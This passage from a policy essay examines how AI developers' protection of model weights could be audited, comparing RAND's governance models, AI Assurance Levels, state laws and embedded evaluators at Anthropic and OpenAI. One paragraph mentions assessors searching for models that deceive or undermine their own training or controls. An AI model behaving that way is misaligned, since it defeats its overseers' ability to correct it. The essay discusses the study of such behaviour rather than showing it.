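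An auditor could check a promise tied to RAND's levels more easily than a promise of "strong" security, because RAND published a list of measures for each level. But nobody outside these companies currently certifies that they keep such promises. OpenAI and Anthropic hold ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, but they present both as covering their commercial products. These outside checks therefore concern customers' data and services, while the promises about weights are in documents that the companies assess themselves. Illinois will at least require an outsider to compare those documents with what the company does.

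### RAND's four models of governance

Mitch and colleagues went further than the state laws and designed four arrangements for AI developers, which they rated as follows:

| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
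| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Under the first arrangement, Congress would give an agency in the Commerce Department power over all developers of high-risk models. Developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations would have to implement a fixed list of controls and achieve a result, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from reaching the weights. Government staff would inspect them, and teams from the National Security Agency or the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could try to break in.

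For the worst failures, Mitch and colleagues suggest penalties that start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to a total of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with revenue of $500 million would reach that cap with the first $10 million, so the daily penalties would add nothing. Such a company would worry more about the agency's power to halt the training or release of a model.

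The second arrangement would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. A developer would choose an accredited assessor, and an authorisation might last two years. This would close a gap that Mitch and colleagues point out: agencies can now use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services, although the developers have not applied the full set of controls to their own development systems.

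The required protection would depend on the agency's data. Personnel records would need SL1 to SL3, law enforcement data SL4, and secret intelligence SL5. The bottom tier is very wide, ranging from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates. No existing facility makes full use of a leading model at SL5, so intelligence agencies would have to do without such models or sign waivers. The Pentagon planned to use waivers when CMMC ran short of assessors.

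In the third arrangement, developers would join a consortium that writes the requirements, accredits auditors and lists certified models in a public register. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. Mitch and colleagues admit that the consortium might struggle to punish anyone. They say the industry schemes for electricity and card payments both relied on powers authorised by government, whereas an AI consortium could rely only on reputation.

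The fourth would offer developers help without a certificate, including shared intelligence, government penetration tests and staff vetting. A developer that wanted to improve could learn a great deal from this help, but no developer would have to use it.

The ratings are judgments based on seven case studies and on interviews, and nobody has tried any of the four arrangements on AI developers. The most doubtful rating is "high" compliance under a government mandate. US health providers had a legal duty to protect data, but auditors found that most had not properly analysed their risks. The mandate includes inspectors to prevent this, so its rating assumes that Congress would keep paying for them.

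### How sure is the auditor?

RAND's security levels describe the attacker that a system should withstand. Brundage and colleagues propose another scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Length of the work | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, and mostly the company's own account of the rest | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
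| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, sampled logs, interviews across several teams | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Access to all models, systems and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Evidence that would expose deliberate deception, including hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

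They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The dates for the two highest levels assume that heavy investment begins soon, and the costs are rough estimates.

A certificate of weight protection would need two grades, one for the level of security and one for how thoroughly the auditor checked it. An auditor who spends three weeks reading a company's documents and concludes that it meets SL4 has mostly repeated the company's own account of its security. A lower grade of SL2 from an auditor who had full access to another company for two years is far more reliable, but a buyer who saw only the SL grades would wrongly choose the first company.

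A forgotten copy of the weights illustrates how the levels differ. Suppose a developer has 200 storage systems and one of them holds a copy that nobody approved. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's list of where the weights are, so the auditor will miss the copy unless the company already knows about it. At AAL-2, an auditor who samples 40 systems at random has a 20% chance of finding it. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine all 200 systems and keep monitoring them. The company may be honest in all three cases, but at AAL-4 the auditor also allows for the possibility that it has hidden a 201st system.

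The rules on auditor independence also get stricter. At AAL-2, auditors would wait through a cooling-off period before moving between audit work and industry, and would avoid depending on one client for their income. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would pay for the audit. This was one of the changes in the Gujarat pollution experiment, but the Illinois act does not include it. At AAL-4, several teams would check the developer separately.

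Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover the whole company, partly because a developer could protect its public service well but leave its weight storage or training systems exposed. They note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which stand to gain work if audits spread. Their proposals on payment and oversight would also constrain auditors, which counts somewhat in their favour.

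### Assessors inside the companies

The closest existing practice to this proposal began in 2026, when AI companies started bringing outside evaluators into their offices. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such a team "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared the idea to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October Anthropic announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun this work. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

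METR's first report from this work, which appeared in November, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That topic has little to do with weight security, but the report shows how the arrangement works. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. That is a little over six person-months, about twice the effort a laboratory puts into testing one new smartcard chip at the strictest grade.

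METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the report, and it told the evaluators it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

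A report on weight protection would probably leave out even more of its evidence, because a list of weaknesses helps thieves as well as competitors. METR's right to describe the gaps would be very useful there. Most SOC 2 reports go only to customers who promise to keep them confidential, whereas anyone can read METR's conclusion and see that much of the evidence for it is missing. But readers still cannot check the conclusion, so they have to decide whether to trust METR.

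Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges writes that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with such ties might have to step aside.

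METR is financially more independent than an ordinary certifier. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. A firm that writes SOC 2 reports depends on fees from the companies it examines. The objection about authority is harder to answer. The comparison with banking will remain weak as long as Anthropic can dismiss METR, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

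OpenAI's programme gives assessors less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their own training or controls. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

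OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, though he thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House Accord. He also praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily. OpenAI could therefore choose to give assessors less access next year.

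The announced work of Apollo Research and Transluce concerns how models behave. An assessor might notice a security weakness but would not be looking for one. If the companies extended these programmes to weight protection, they would need different people, since someone good at detecting deceptive models may know little about door locks or network hardware.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

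Someone has to decide which evaluators are competent. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would need no licence under the bill, and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. The Illinois audit could depend on the final wording of such a clause.

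If evaluators need no licence, the developer judges whether its own auditor is competent, as it will in Illinois. Licensing would let a government refuse unqualified firms and would give evaluators a licence they could lose. But it could also recreate the shortage of assessors that contributed to the failure of CMMC's outside assessments, because the first developers would have to wait while an agency decided which evaluators to approve. The agency might approve the few organisations that already do this work and make it hard for others to enter.

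Licences did little to discourage poor work by Common Criteria laboratories, because the authorities seemed unwilling to withdraw a licence. Regular rechecks of evaluators' reports would probably achieve more, and Congress could require rechecks whether or not it also required evaluators to have licences.

Brundage and colleagues propose an arrangement between the two bills' positions. An accreditation programme would recognise auditors by grade and speciality. A separate non-profit body, modelled on the board that oversees American company auditors, would inspect the auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. The government would approve the body's standards. This would keep specialists in charge of the technical rules. With perhaps three competent evaluators, though, the body would be as reluctant as any government to revoke the accreditation of one.

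### Five questions for each scheme

The history of certification suggests asking what a scheme covers, what it tests, how independent the evaluator is, how quickly the result becomes outdated and who has to take part. The table below compares the rules and proposals above on these points, with the certificates that developers hold now in the first row.

| Rule or proposal | Boundary | Test | Evaluator independence | Freshness | Compulsion |
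|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 and SOC 2, as held now | Named commercial products | How the company manages security; whether controls operate | Developer chooses and pays | Yearly | Customers ask for them |
| California and New York | Unreleased weights, wherever they are | No outside test required | No required evaluator | Developer updates its own framework | Law |
| Illinois | Same | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | Developer chooses and pays; no financial ties | Yearly | Law, from 2028 |
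| EU code of practice | The model and its infrastructure | Listed measures or equivalents | Regulator supervises; no certificate | Duty continues through the model's life | Optional code under a binding law |
| US defence act for 2026 | AI that the Pentagon acquires | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | Contract |
| RAND: government standards | High-risk models and the systems around them | Inspections and government attacks | Government staff | Regular audits, quarterly reports | Law, with power to halt work |
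| RAND: federal authorisation | Models that agencies use, including their development | Audit and scans | Developer chooses from accredited assessors | About two years, with monitoring | Condition of federal sales |
| RAND: industry certification | Models that members register | Audit against the industry's list | Industry body accredits auditors | Monitoring and periodic reassessment | Voluntary to join |
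| RAND: self-regulation | Whatever the developer offers | Optional government attacks | Government testers | Depends on the developer | None |
| AAL-1 and AAL-2 | One system, then several systems and wider practices | Documents and interviews, then direct evidence from samples | Disclosed conflicts, then cooling-off periods | Short-lived, then partly monitored | None unless a law or buyer adds it |
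| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | The whole company | Direct verification, then tests for deception | Others pay, then several separate teams | Continuous | Same |
| Embedded assessors | Whatever the company agrees to | So far, mainly model behaviour and the pace of research | Company controls access and can redact | While the assessors stay | Voluntary pledge |
| Licences for evaluators | No effect | No effect, unless tied to a method | Government could exclude a bad evaluator | No effect | Would need an act of Congress |

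None of the three state laws requires anyone to try to steal the weights. The proposals that come closest to a full answer have not been put into practice. RAND's government model would compel developers most strongly and use the strongest attackers, while the upper assurance levels would set stricter terms for private auditors. A legislature could combine them by requiring an audit at a set assurance level and adding government test attacks for the most capable models.

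### Do auditors create new targets?

Developers can object that every outsider who learns how they protect their weights gives thieves another possible way to steal them. A thief who cannot bribe an employee might bribe an auditor. An audit firm with five AI companies as clients could hold descriptions of all five companies' weaknesses, which would make it a better target than any one of them.

An auditor can check how well a developer guards its weights without holding a copy of them, so the main danger is that the detailed findings leak. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to take notes or remove documents. Brundage and colleagues propose further measures, such as monitored devices supplied by the company, and separate auditors for separate parts of the system so that no one person sees everything. They also report that Anthropic and the UK's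 AI Security Institute have tested software that protects each side's secrets during an evaluation, though so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

These precautions deal with much of the objection, but some of them make the auditor harder to check. If an auditor keeps no notes or copies, a second auditor has nothing to review, and an oversight body cannot tell whether the audit was careful. A better compromise would be to keep the auditor's full working papers in a locked room at the developer's site, sealed so that the developer could not alter them, and let the oversight body read them there.

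### Do the rules favour large firms?

A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 10% for one with $10 million. The protection costs far more than the audit, so strict rules could leave only today's largest companies able to compete. Legislators have responded mainly by exempting smaller firms. In Illinois, a developer with $400 million in revenue must file transparency and incident reports with the state, but doesn't need a framework for weight security or an auditor, even if its model is as capable as any on the market.

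A model's value to a thief doesn't depend on its owner's revenue, so an intelligence agency could use the exemption to choose its targets. Mitch and colleagues avoid this by basing their government scheme on the computing power used to train a model, with lighter duties for developers of smaller models. But their middle tier starts at 10²³ operations, about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The scheme would therefore require yearly audits of companies whose weights nobody needs to steal, because better ones are free to download.

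The EU's code exempts a model from the security commitment if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one. The threshold therefore rises as published models improve, and a start-up has to pay for strong protection only when it has something worth stealing. Such a start-up might still be unable to afford SL3, let alone SL4. It could rent space in a facility that a larger company or the government had already secured, but it would then depend on a competitor or the state.

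### Can only a government judge defence against states?

Private auditors don't know which unpublished software flaws a foreign intelligence service holds, and they cannot legally imitate everything it would do. On this view, a private certificate at SL4 or above would be a guess, and an Illinois audit would have the same problem because the state has no intelligence service to draw on. The main proposals are largely consistent with this view. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 to need government involvement, partly for access to national security information, and Mitch and colleagues would have government teams test the largest developers by attacking them.

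But state attackers also use openings that any competent auditor could find. Russian intelligence got into Microsoft through an old test account, which a private auditor with a complete list of accounts could have found in an afternoon, without a security clearance. An auditor can also count the copies of the weights, measure how fast data can leave a cluster and try to walk into the building. A developer that fails those checks is not ready for a test by the National Security Agency, which should not spend its time looking for such basic flaws.

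A government also has a stake in the result, because its agencies want the newest models quickly. The Pentagon suspended its own outside checks partly because they slowed its suppliers. If the same government buys the models and judges their protection in secret, the public cannot tell when it lowers the standard. One remedy would be to let a few private auditors with security clearances watch the government's attacks and state publicly whether the developer had fixed what the attackers found.
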